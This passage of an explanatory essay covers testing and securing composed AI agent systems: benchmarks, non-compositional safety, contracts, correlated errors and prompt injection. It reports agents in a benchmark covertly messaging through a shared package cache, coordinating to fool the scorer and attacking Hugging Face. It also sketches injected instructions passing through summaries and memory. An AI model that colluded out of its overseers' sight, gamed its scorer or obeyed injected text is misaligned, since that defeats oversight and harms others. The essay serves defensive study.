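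The main table gives one score per system and no range from repeated runs. Sakana AI did report repeated runs for a separate experiment in improving a small language model's training. All systems had the same scaffold and the same budget of 123 trials. Fugu-Ultra finished with an average error of 0.9774, and the best single model finished with 0.9781. The standard deviations over three runs were 0.0019 and 0.0011, both larger than the difference between the averages. Sakana AI calls the gains modest but consistent, but three runs per system are too few to rule out luck.

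Equal limits on turns or trials would not guarantee equal computation, since Fugu-Ultra can call several models for one request. The scores also omit qualities that customers notice, such as speed and cost. In early reactions collected by The Decoder, the researcher Ethan Mollick complained that Fugu-Ultra took 30 minutes on his usual coding tests. Another user had it build a simple game in 22 minutes for $7.32. Opus 4.8 took 79 minutes and cost $37.85, but he preferred its game. These are single trials, and their evidence on speed and cost is mixed.

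Fugu-Ultra scored higher than all three single models in the comparison on seven of the eleven benchmarks, tied for the top score on one, and trailed at least one of them on three. These results are fairly good evidence that the June 2026 system could match, and sometimes beat, the best model in its pool on hard tasks with clear answers, but they are weak evidence for any particular lead of a few points.

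The June results are even less informative about the current version. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) announced a new pool in September and claimed the best or joint-best score on five of eight benchmarks. None of those five appeared in June's main comparison, and one of them, SWEFish, is Sakana AI's internal benchmark. Although the name and interface stayed the same, a customer could not tell from the two sets of results how much the system had improved.

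### From a good score to a decision to deploy

Suppose the expense assistant completes 95% of the tasks in a whole-system benchmark. To conclude that it is fit to deploy, the company has to accept all of the following:

1. The grader marked the runs correctly.
2. Passing the tasks required the ability that the company cares about.
3. The company will run the configuration that took the test.
4. Its employees' requests resemble the benchmark's tasks.
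5. The company can afford the failures that remain.
6. The parts will go on behaving as they did on the day of the test.

Zhu and colleagues' checklist helps with the grader and the choice of tasks, and a company can improve both by writing tests from its own past claims. Those tests will also resemble the work, though not perfectly, because employees ask for new things once an assistant is available, and people who want to cheat it will look for requests that the test left out.

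A 95% pass rate doesn't show how serious the failures are. On 100,000 requests, the assistant fails 5,000. If it leaves nearly all of these for a clerk, the company loses some time. If 50 of them are refunds sent to the wrong account, the company may lose money and its employees' trust, but the score is the same. The score would also be the same if the assistant had cheated on some of the requests it passed.

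Running the tested configuration sounds easy, but a composed system has many. Give the assistant four slots for models, one each for planning, looking up charges, reading receipts and drafting messages. With six possible models in each slot, there are

6⁴ = 1,296

configurations, before anyone changes a prompt, a tool or a scaffold. HAL's runs cost about $1.84 each on average. At that price, testing every configuration once on 100 tasks would cost about $240,000, and a single run would still not separate small differences from noise.

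A learned router doesn't use all the configurations equally, and its choices depend on the request. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of requests of type *x*, let *r*(*c*|*x*) be the probability that the router chooses configuration *c* for them, and let *s*(*c*, *x*) be that configuration's success rate. The system's score is

*S* = Σₓ *p*(*x*) Σ_c *r*(*c*|*x*) *s*(*c*, *x*).

A composed system's score can change even if every model stays the same. Suppose one configuration handles routine claims and succeeds 95% of the time, while another handles disputes and succeeds 70% of the time. If disputes are 10% of the benchmark, the system scores 92.5%. If disputes later make up 40% of actual requests, its success rate falls to 85%. A new version of the router could cause a similar drop by changing which configuration handles each request.

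Benchmarks hardly test rare configurations. If the router uses one for 1% of requests, a 300-task benchmark will test it about three times. Those three runs could all succeed even if the configuration fails one time in four.

### Retesting, worst cases and full records

Engineers who test ordinary software also face too many combinations, and they often settle for *pairwise testing*, which uses a small set of configurations in which every two options appear together at least once. For four slots with six models each, 37 configurations are enough. At HAL's average price, running 100 tasks on each would cost about $6,800. This would reveal if one drafting model misinterprets a planner's instructions. It could miss a failure that occurs only when three particular models are combined, and it gives little information about how often the router would choose a bad pair.

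Retesting after each swap keeps the results current. If the company replaces one model that was available in all four slots, 671 of the 1,296 configurations change, so testing that model alone isn't enough. The company could rerun the 37 configurations and repeat some unchanged ones to measure how much scores vary by chance. Smaller differences take more tasks to detect. Liu and Han calculate that one run per side on 445 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about five points, whereas 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time.

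The company knows to retest when it swaps a component, but not when a supplier silently updates one or the hotel chain's agent changes. It therefore also needs regular tests, though it would still learn of such a change only at the next test.

Engineers can test for worst cases, which an average score doesn't measure, by overriding the router and forcing difficult requests through the weakest permitted models. They can also include forged invoices, illegible totals and a hotel that says "approved" without paying, and count harmful actions separately from ordinary failures. If no forced combination can pay the wrong account, the company has less reason to worry about which one the router picks.

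The lowest score in a large search may be partly due to chance, however. Suppose that all 1,296 configurations succeed 90% of the time, and engineers test each on 100 tasks. The worst would still probably score about 80%. Retesting the lowest scorers on new tasks would show which are actually worse. A search also finds only the failures that somebody thought to test for, and an attacker has time to look for others.

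Publishing the full configuration lets other people judge whether a score applies to them. *Position* (2026), a paper on programming benchmarks, recommends that leaderboards require submissions to state the model, the scaffold's version, the dataset's version and an exact identifier for the test environment. For a composed system, the record should also list the pool of models, the router's version, the budget, the number of retries and the model that handled each step. Without those details, nobody can tell whether two scores for "Fugu-Ultra" came from the same system.

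Records of the runs are even more useful than a list of parts, because they let outsiders find shortcuts that a grader missed. Kapoor and colleagues published theirs, which include about 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. The expense company's records contain employees' names and receipts, so it could not simply publish them, but it could publish runs on invented claims or give an auditor access to the real ones. Either way, the records would still lack the hotel chain's part of each refund.

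## Composition: why safe parts do not guarantee a safe system

Testing each part once is less expensive than testing all 1,296 configurations, but it shows that every combination is safe only if the safety property being tested is *compositional*. A property is compositional if a system has it whenever each of its parts has it. Formally, *P* is compositional if *P*(*A*) and *P*(*B*) together imply *P*(*A* ∘ *B*), where *A* ∘ *B* is the system made by connecting *A* and *B*.

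A property is compositional if a system has it whenever all of its parts do. Having no tool that deletes ledger entries is compositional, because connecting two parts that lack such a tool doesn't create one. But a system can cost more than €1 per request even if each part costs less, as when two parts cost 60 cents each. Many of the properties that people mean by "safe" are also not compositional.

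### A leak that needs two agents

Suppose a company has two agents, one that can read payroll records but not send email, and another that can email anyone but not read payroll records. Neither can send salaries to an outsider on its own, so each passes a test for leaks. An engineer then connects them so that the first can email monthly reports through the second. The combined system can now send a salary list to an outsider, although neither agent has changed.

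Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, writes such cases as rules that need several capabilities at once:

{read payroll, send email} → leak payroll.

The *closure* of a set of capabilities, cl(*A*), contains everything the system can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Here

cl({read payroll}) = {read payroll},
cl({send email}) = {send email},
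cl({read payroll, send email}) = {read payroll, send email, leak payroll}.

Two safe sets of capabilities can have an unsafe union, so safety in this sense is not compositional. The proof uses three capabilities and one rule. Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have long known about this effect, and presents the work as applying it to AI agents.

Rules of this form are common in ordinary tasks. Spera found that 42.6% of 900 records of agents using tools contained a step with several joint prerequisites, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight. The figure comes from two datasets, with two more still pending, and it doesn't measure how often such steps are dangerous.

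Spera also proposes a way to check groups of agents. Engineers first list the *minimal unsafe sets*, which are sets of capabilities that are unsafe together but become safe if any one is removed. A group is unsafe exactly when its members' combined capabilities include one of these sets, so the company could use the list to check a new connection quickly.

The list can be very long. If a leak takes 20 steps and either of two capabilities is enough for each step, there are at least 2²⁰ minimal unsafe sets, or more than a million. Spera states that it is also hard (coNP-complete) to decide whether a given set belongs on the list. That cannot be right unless P = NP, because closures are quick to compute, and engineers can test the set and then test it again with each capability removed in turn. A bigger practical problem is that somebody has to know the rules, and nobody knows all the ways payroll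 data can leave a company.

*Runaway Reaction* (2026) describes the same one-way relation for skills, the packaged instructions that people add to agents. If a combination of two skills is safe, each skill is safe, but two safe skills can form an unsafe combination. A skill with three capabilities allows 15 sequences that use each capability at most once, while two such skills together allow 1,956. Checking the skills separately covers 30 of these and leaves 1,926 unchecked, though most of those are probably harmless.

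### Secure systems that became insecure when joined

Security researchers encountered this problem when organisations began linking their computers. The US government guidance *The Design and Evaluation of INFOSEC Systems* called it "the composition problem".

Gong and Qian's *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation* gives an example from the early 1990s in which a corporation buys a research organisation. In the research organisation, Alice supervises Bob and may read his files, but he may not read hers. In the corporation, Diana may read the files of Charles, a vice-president. After the merger, administrators let Charles read Alice's files and Bob read Diana's. Bob can now reach Alice's files through Diana and Charles, even though each original system was secure and each new permission looks reasonable.

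Gong and Qian propose two principles for linking systems: whatever each system allowed before must stay allowed, and whatever it refused must stay refused, even by an indirect route. Software can quickly check whether a given set of links obeys both principles. Finding the largest set that does is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that always works. A company can therefore check the links its engineers propose much more easily than it can find the largest safe set.

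Spera claims that the failure cannot arise if every rule has a single precondition, which is true when the links between capabilities are fixed in advance. But the merger added links, so a simple chain of such rules was enough to cause the failure. The payroll leak happens the same way, because connecting the two agents adds the missing middle link between the payroll records and the outside inbox.

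Connecting systems can also reveal a secret without giving anyone access to it. *Noninterference* requires that nothing people without clearance see depends on what people with clearance do. In *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, McCullough (1988) showed that systems that each meet this requirement can fail to meet it once connected.

A standard example uses two systems that handle secret messages. Each publishes only whether the total number of messages it has sent and received is odd or even. Each also sends dummy messages at random, so its published result alone reveals nothing about the secret messages it received. The two systems are then connected so that each sends all its messages to the other, while one also receives secret messages from outside. Both count every message that passes between them, so if they stop counting at the same moment and one publishes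 "odd" and the other "even", an observer can infer that at least one secret message arrived from outside.

Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved when systems are composed without feedback between them. Agents rely on feedback, so this result does not cover them. For example, the hotel's agent asks for a cancellation number, and the answer affects what it asks or does next.

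Some stricter properties still hold when parts are combined with feedback. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one called restrictiveness, and *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) describes a simpler one, separability. So engineers can sometimes get a guarantee for the whole system by requiring a stricter property of each part.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued more broadly in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety belongs to a whole system, because accidents can happen when every component works as specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. The spacecraft's legs probably produced a brief, expected signal as they unfolded, and the software treated this as contact with the ground and shut down the engines. Both the legs and the software met their specifications. The document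 model that guesses illegible totals causes a smaller accident of the same kind if no contract forbids guessing.

Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, similarly treat the safety of AI agents as an architectural property that engineers must design together with the system's capabilities. They divide responsibility for safety between the model's supplier and the agent's builder.

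### The argument from safe parts

A company might still approve its expense assistant on the following grounds:

1. Each part is safe in tests.
2. The parts interact only through declared interfaces.
3. Deployment resembles the tests.
4. Therefore the system is safe.

The two payroll agents satisfy the first two premises, and their daily work may look just like their tests. The conclusion is still false, because the argument also depends on a system having the tested property whenever each of its parts does. A defender could reply that deployment did not resemble the tests, since neither agent had been tested while connected to the other, but then the company would have to test every combination, which the argument was meant to avoid.

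The premises are also doubtful. A test of one part is little evidence about the parts around it. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) points out that measuring an orchestrator's safety does not establish the safety of the system that contains it, and argues that a system's safety largely tracks that of its least safe model. This is a good reason not to rely on an average, but a system can still be safer or less safe than its least safe model. The payroll system is less safe than either of its agents. The expense assistant may be safer than its least safe model, because the scaffold stops unapproved changes above €500 whichever model proposes them.

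The premise about declared interfaces failed badly in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit flaws in software, with tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes. The agents were supposed to have no contact with each other, but they could all install software packages through the same service, Artifactory.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how agents came to use this service as a message board. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Artifactory did not separate its users' activity, so the agents could see traces of what others had installed. They could also create directories in its cache, needing only permission to install packages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used such directories to exchange more than 70,000 messages and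 files.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of faults in the benchmark, and they were looking for a general way to fool the automated scorer. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. METR examined 30 randomly chosen runs, and in nine of them the agent had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

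These numbers are approximate because METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and its data lacked a small part of the communication. Many agents were trying to cheat before they found the board, so the incident doesn't show that safe agents became unsafe by meeting. It does show that a list of declared interfaces can omit one that works. Testing a single agent could not have revealed the problem, because that agent would have had nobody to write to. METR also concluded that the group reached milestones its members could not have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

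An expense assistant has many places that could serve the same purpose. For example, any two agents that can read and write the ledger's comment fields can exchange messages through them, even if no diagram shows a connection.

Deployment may not resemble the tests, because other parts of the system and the people involved can change without notice. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that people can misuse combinations of models that are each safe on their own. Even without an attacker, agents that work well for one person may do worse when several people each have their own, a problem that a test with a single employee would not reveal. *Worse Together* (2026) reports that this arrangement can degrade the whole group's results, and notes that the agents may represent users with competing goals.

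### Assume–guarantee reasoning

The main reply to these objections is that the argument can be repaired if each part's specification includes what it needs from the others. In *assume–guarantee reasoning*, engineers describe a part by two statements: *E*, what it assumes about its surroundings, and *M*, what it guarantees as long as the assumption holds. Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, give a rule for combining such parts. A system guarantees *M* under the assumption *E* if

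- each part *i* guarantees *M*ᵢ whenever its surroundings satisfy *E*ᵢ;
- the guarantees *M*₁, …, *M*ₙ together imply *M*; and
- *E* and the parts' guarantees together imply every *E*ᵢ.

The expense company could use the rule to show that no change above €500 enters the ledger unless a person has approved it after seeing correct figures.

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | The ledger server reports correct balances | It never marks a change as approved unless a person has seen those balances and approved it |
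| Ledger server | Every approval mark is proper | It never records a change above €500 without a mark, and never reports a wrong balance |

Together, the two guarantees imply the result the company wants, and each supplies the assumption the other needs. The reasoning is circular, because the balances are right only if earlier approvals were proper, and an approval is proper only if the balances were right.

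The reasoning is still valid. If the ledger starts out correct and either part later breaks its guarantee, there must be a first moment when this happens. Both assumptions have held until then, and a part that meets its specification does not break its guarantee while its assumption has held, so no such moment can exist. In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport later built this order of events into the definition by requiring the guarantee to hold at least one step longer than the assumption.

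Circular reasoning of this kind works for *safety properties*, which state that something never happens, but it can fail for *liveness properties*, which state that something eventually happens. Suppose the hotel's agent will eventually pay if the assistant eventually closes the case, and the assistant will eventually close the case if the hotel eventually pays. If each waits for the other, both meet their specifications and the employee gets nothing. Abadi and Lamport also note that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, so a company needs some liveness properties to ensure that its refunds arrive.

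The limits of an assumption matter just as much when the parts belong to different companies. Abadi and Lamport stress that an assumption describes the surroundings but does not control them. The assistant can assume that "approved" means the hotel will pay. If that assumption is false, the assistant's guarantee no longer applies, even though the assistant has done nothing wrong.

Assume–guarantee reasoning also suggests a repair for the payroll example. The first agent should guarantee that it never passes payroll data to anyone outside a fixed list of cleared parts and people. Its original guarantee, "cannot send email", did not limit where the data could go next. If the same new guarantee holds for every part on the list, the data stays within the list, however many parts it contains.

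This limits how much follows from Spera's proof. Spera concludes that any architecture relying only on component-level guarantees is incomplete, however carefully engineers design the components. That is true for tests of what a part can reach by itself, but much less so for guarantees about what a part passes on. Spera is right, though, that assume–guarantee reasoning checks a fixed system for a chosen property, while a closure shows everything that a growing set of capabilities could reach.

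*CONTINUITY* (2026) adapts the idea to chains of agents and tools, with five conditions that are together sufficient. For payroll data, they are roughly these: the original request must be authentic; each part's assumptions must follow from the guarantees of the parts before it; labels such as "payroll" must stay on the data through each step unless a separate check justifies a change; no part may gain authority without a new grant; and the action that runs must be exactly the one that was approved.

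*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) combines the guarantees of smaller modules to build larger ones, which engineers can then treat as single parts in the next proof. When something changes, such as a payment provider's access policy, engineers can also trace which contracts relied on the old version. But the proofs extend to arbitrary agents only if the system keeps modules isolated, and OpenAI's sandboxes lacked that isolation.

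### Why language models strain the method

Assume–guarantee reasoning requires a true statement about how each part behaves, and for a language model the best available statement is usually a rate. Suppose that part *i* breaks its guarantee on at most a fraction εᵢ of requests while its assumption holds. The same argument about the first failure then gives

P(some part breaks its guarantee) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ,

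without assuming that the parts fail independently. With six parts at 1% each, the limit is 6%, or 6,000 of 100,000 requests. To bring this down to 60 requests, each part would have to fail no more than once in 10,000, and it would take about 30,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident of that for a single part.

The formula needs a limit εᵢ that holds for every situation satisfying the assumption, but a test measures an average over the situations its designers thought of. A measured failure rate of 1% may be irrelevant if an attacker sends the same difficult receipt a thousand times. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that safe deployment needs some probabilistic version of the method, which seems right for guarantees that depend on a model.

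Assumptions about natural language are hard to check too. Software can test whether an amount is below €500, but it cannot reliably test whether a message contains an instruction or whether a summary still reveals a salary. If an agent reads that Anna earns €4,200 and writes that she earns slightly more than Ben, a filter that looks for amounts will find nothing. The company could label everything the agent writes after reading payroll as payroll data. This is much safer, but the agent could then no longer ask the email agent to send even unrelated messages, such as the lunch menu.

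Someone also has to translate the company's rules into formal statements, and models are unreliable at this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify and verify agents' behaviour. On one benchmark, 96.1% of models' translations into a formal planning language had the right grammar, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. If a rule is mistranslated, even a perfect verifier will give the company false confidence that the system follows the original rule.

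Connecting agents also makes verification harder. Ten agents with 100 possible states each have 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, joint states. Dantas and colleagues explain that a standard kind of check that takes polynomial time for one agent becomes PSPACE-complete for several running side by side, so probably no efficient method works for all cases. No algorithm can determine in general what a group of agents could bring about when none can see the others' internal states. Special cases may be manageable, but the two multi-agent studies in the review avoided the difficulty by treating the whole system as a single machine.

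Proving properties of the whole system at once is sometimes easier than dividing the proof among components. Lamport came to this view, as the title of his paper *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder* suggests. But a proof about the whole requires a description of every part. The company has no description of the hotel's agent, so it has to reason from what the hotel promises.

### Property lists and runtime contracts

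Formal work on agents in 2025 and 2026 has partly been about deciding what to promise. Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, model a system that uses both MCP and A2A. They list 16 properties for the agent that deals with the user and 14 for the tasks it hands out. The first is that every request eventually gets a response:

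AG(request → AF response).

AG means "at every point in every possible run", and AF means "at some point from then on, in every run". Another property in their financial example is that the investment agent never invests before a planning agent has calculated the risk.

The lists give engineers specific properties to check. They also cover exchanges that cross between MCP and A2A, which separate analyses of the two protocols would miss. But the property about responses is a liveness property, and if the request depends on the hotel, the company cannot guarantee it alone. It can guarantee a weaker version, in which the assistant reports if the hotel has not answered after five days.

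Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, avoid the need to prove anything about the model by placing a checker between an agent and its tools. In their refund example, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. Their system, ContrAgent, turns each contract into a small state machine that follows the sequence of tool calls. It blocks a call that would permanently break the contract, and it can check records of past runs against the same contract.

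Ordinary software then enforces the guarantee, so it holds even if the model acts against it. This is the best answer to the problem of failure rates, at least for rules about what must never happen. ContrAgent also distinguishes a failed assumption from a broken guarantee, so the company could tell whether the policy service or the agent was at fault. On four benchmarks, ContrAgent was competitive with methods that use a model as a judge, and its checks during a run were far faster. Xiao and colleagues call their work a first step towards composing agents' contracts, so they haven't yet proved anything about a system of many agents.

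### Whether checks at the boundary are enough

Some engineers would conclude that the models' behaviour hardly matters if the checks on their tools are good. Alenezi would put those checks in a policy gateway, so that no model can call a tool directly. Dantas and colleagues note that such a check can take milliseconds.

A gateway that monitors all of a system's actions could stop the payroll leak by refusing any outside email that draws on payroll data. Two gateways that each monitor one agent could not stop it, because one would detect only an agent reading payroll and sending a permitted message, and the other only an agent mailing a report. Boundary checks therefore work best when one boundary surrounds the whole system and every effect crosses it. OpenAI's agents crossed their boundary through a permitted service, and a rule about which packages they could install would not have covered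 what they wrote in the service's cache.

Blocking bad actions also doesn't ensure good results. In one study reviewed by Dantas and colleagues, a checker stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions in simulated customer service, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents often found another unsafe route, for example by making up an identifier. Dantas and colleagues give this finding their lowest certainty rating because it comes from one study of one kind of task. The finding still suggests that the expense company should count the refunds its assistant settles correctly as well as the actions its gateway blocks.

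Other researchers think the most serious risks arise in groups of agents. Lewis Hammond and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), distinguish three ways groups fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may cooperate when people do not want them to. They call the last collusion, and the message board is a clear example. An example of poor coordination would be a hundred companies' assistants all resending their refund requests when a hotel is slow to respond. Each request could pass its company's gateway, but together they could still crash the hotel's system.

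Nenad Tomašev and colleagues argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents with complementary skills, even though no single agent has it. If so, developers who test only individual models could miss it. Drexler regarded a collection of narrow services as safer than a general agent, but Tomašev and colleagues think such a collection itself needs supervision. They propose controlled markets in which agents deal with one another under rules about auditing, reputation and oversight.

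The July incident supports part of this view, since the agents divided up work and together achieved things that none could have achieved alone. But the agents came from a small number of models, and most pursued the same aim in one company's test, so the incident is weaker evidence about agents with different skills and owners.

The two positions are compatible when one company runs the system, because it can put a single gateway around all its agents and also watch how they behave as a group. They are no longer compatible when the agents belong to several companies. The expense company's gateway can block a payment or an email, but it cannot monitor the other assistants writing to the same hotel or what the hotel's agent does with the booking data.

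## Propagation: how errors, instructions and authority pass between parts

The hotel's agent reaches the company only through messages. A message may contain a mistake, text that a model treats as an instruction, or a request that relies on someone else's permission. Any of these can spread to parts of the assistant that never dealt with the hotel.

### How errors build up in a chain

Suppose that a request goes through ten steps, each step works 98% of the time, and one failed step spoils the result. If the failures are independent, the whole chain works

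0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%

of the time. Dropping the assumption of independence mostly helps. If every step failed on the same awkward receipts, 98% of requests would come through intact. If no two steps ever failed on the same request, 80% would.

Dividing the work among more agents doesn't solve the problem. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that agents in a tree work on different subtasks, so no agent duplicates another's work and every subtask has to succeed. The refund request, for example, fails if the amount is wrong, even if the cancellation number is correct.

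An error can also appear better supported as more agents repeat it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracked the share of agents that adopted a marked error planted in the first agent's instructions. In chain-shaped workflows, the share rose one step at a time. In a more connected group, an agent may receive the same error from several others. If five agents hold the error and each independently has a 20% chance of passing it to another agent, that agent has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of adopting it. An orchestrator that treats five matching reports as confirmation may be counting the same error five times.

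### Checkers with the same blind spots

The usual remedy is a second model that checks the first. If a worker model gets 10% of receipts wrong and the checker misses 20% of those errors, 2% of receipts still go through wrong. If the two models tend to make the same mistakes and the checker misses 60% of the errors, 6% of receipts go through wrong.

A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, covers both cases. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the rates at which two models accept a false claim when each judges it separately, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Both models accept the claim at a rate of

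*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

With *p*₁ at 10% and *p*₂ at 20%, this comes to 2% plus 12% times ρ. A correlation of one third therefore raises the rate from 2% to 6%.

Different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from another. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Shared wrong answers were more common between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer in more than 99.8% of the cases where both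 were wrong.

They also simulated a job market with real CVs, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Similarly, a hundred companies with different expense assistants might all reject the same unusual receipt.

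Larger panels of checkers help less than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. With *k* = 9 and φ = 0.391, that is 2.18 votes, and an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel scored 72.0% overall and its best member 71.8%. The correct answers were majority votes among 100 people who often disagreed, so some shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But Kohli found about two effective votes on a different kind of task as well, in which the judges compared pairs of answers.

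Pairwise correlations can also fail to show how often all the models are wrong together. If three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and no two models' errors are correlated, all three might be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) therefore measured how often every model in a pool fails at once. All 67 models tested were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate that the pairwise correlations predicted. No router or vote could have answered those 17 correctly. Some of these failures may come from errors in the answer key or the marking, since the best models now solve nearly all problems of this kind.

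A common recommendation is to use a checker from a different supplier than the model it checks. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models on true-or-false claims, using a simple classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another type of classifier. Errors in the models' written answers had similar correlations to those read from activations.

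The formula shows why the gain is so small. In the receipt example, 6.3% of receipts get through with errors when the correlation is 0.36, and 5.1% when it is 0.26. If the company instead used a checker from the same family that was wrong 10% of the time rather than 20%, only 4.2% would get through with errors. Chen found that a varied group does better than a uniform one when the checkers are equally good, so diversity is worth having in that case, but it is a poor reason to accept a weaker checker.

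Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The company could ask both models whether a receipt's total is above €300 and, separately, whether it is €300 or less. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. The test doubles the number of questions and cannot detect errors that the models make consistently, such as both reading €180 as €780.

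Any checker also raises false alarms. Out of 100,000 receipts, the checker that misses 20% of errors would catch 8,000 of the 10,000 wrong readings. If it also rejected 5% of the correct readings, it would send 4,500 good receipts to a clerk. For amounts, the company can do better with a different kind of check, such as software that compares the total with the card statement. Such software also has faults, but there is little reason for it to fail on the same receipts as a language model.

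### Why teams of agents fail

Much of what goes wrong between agents involves no factual error. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular frameworks for building such systems. Human experts read records of their runs, and the researchers sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, missing or weak checks of the result, and misalignment between agents, in which agents ignore, withhold or misunderstand what others need. Misalignment occurred even when all the agents ran in the same framework and wrote to one another in ordinary language, so a standard message format would not prevent it. The models were much weaker than today's, which probably affects how often each type of failure occurs more than whether it can occur.

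Later studies have found similar failures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that forecast the outcomes of prediction markets. In one pipeline, the later agents produced a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another case, the agents criticised one another's forecasts until a correct minority gave up its view, which shows that peer review among agents can remove right answers as well as wrong ones.

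*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies communication failures to help engineers detect problems early. The classification is based only on runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it does not show how often the same patterns occur in successful runs. An alarm based on it might go off in many of those runs too.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) has the best-known figures on error propagation. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All 260 combinations had the same prompts, tools and total computation.

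| Design | How the agents work | Average success | Reasoning turns | Error amplification in the run records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Alone | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Separately; software joins their answers unchecked | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | In rounds of debate | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | Under an orchestrator that checks their work | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
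| Hybrid | Under an orchestrator, with some direct contact | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The last column is an estimate, based on the text of the runs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. People often quote it as if independent agents made 17 times as many mistakes as single agents, but the independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and the single agents on 53%, which is about 1.2 times as many. Debating teams had the highest success rate, although their amplification figure was nearly twice that of centralised teams.

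In the study's statistical model, amplification did not significantly predict success once the other measures of coordination were included. This is weak evidence that amplification is unimportant, because Kim, Gu and colleagues used a single amplification figure for each design across all six benchmarks. The data do support the more modest claim that joining unchecked answers is a bad way to use several agents.

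Whether a team helped depended on the task. Centralised teams raised the success rate on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, because different agents could research filings, news and operations at the same time. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, success fell from 56.8% for a single agent to 28.2% for a centralised team and 17.0% for an independent team. The refund is closer to the Minecraft tasks, because the agents must find the charge before they can ask the hotel for the money.

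### Instructions inside data

*Prompt injection* is text in data or messages that an agent wrongly treats as instructions. A language model receives its owner's rules, the user's request and the contents of an email as one stream of text. Training teaches it to give the rules priority, but its architecture does not guarantee that it will.

In a composed system, the text can pass through several parts before it does any harm. Suppose the hotel's confirmation email contains a sentence addressed to AI assistants, and the small model includes that sentence in its summary of the email. The orchestrator then receives the sentence from one of the company's own models, which is honest and works as designed, so a rule to trust messages from the company's own agents lets it through. A cryptographic signature would not help either, because it proves who sent the summary, not where its words came from.

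The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes this as a risk to whole pipelines, in which one agent's output becomes the next one's input. It recommends treating every output as untrusted, even when it comes from a component that has passed a security check. Wibowo and Polyzos apply the same caution to memory. If the assistant stores the hotel's sentence as a fact about the hotel, that stored sentence could affect a different employee's request weeks later, when nobody is looking at the email any more.

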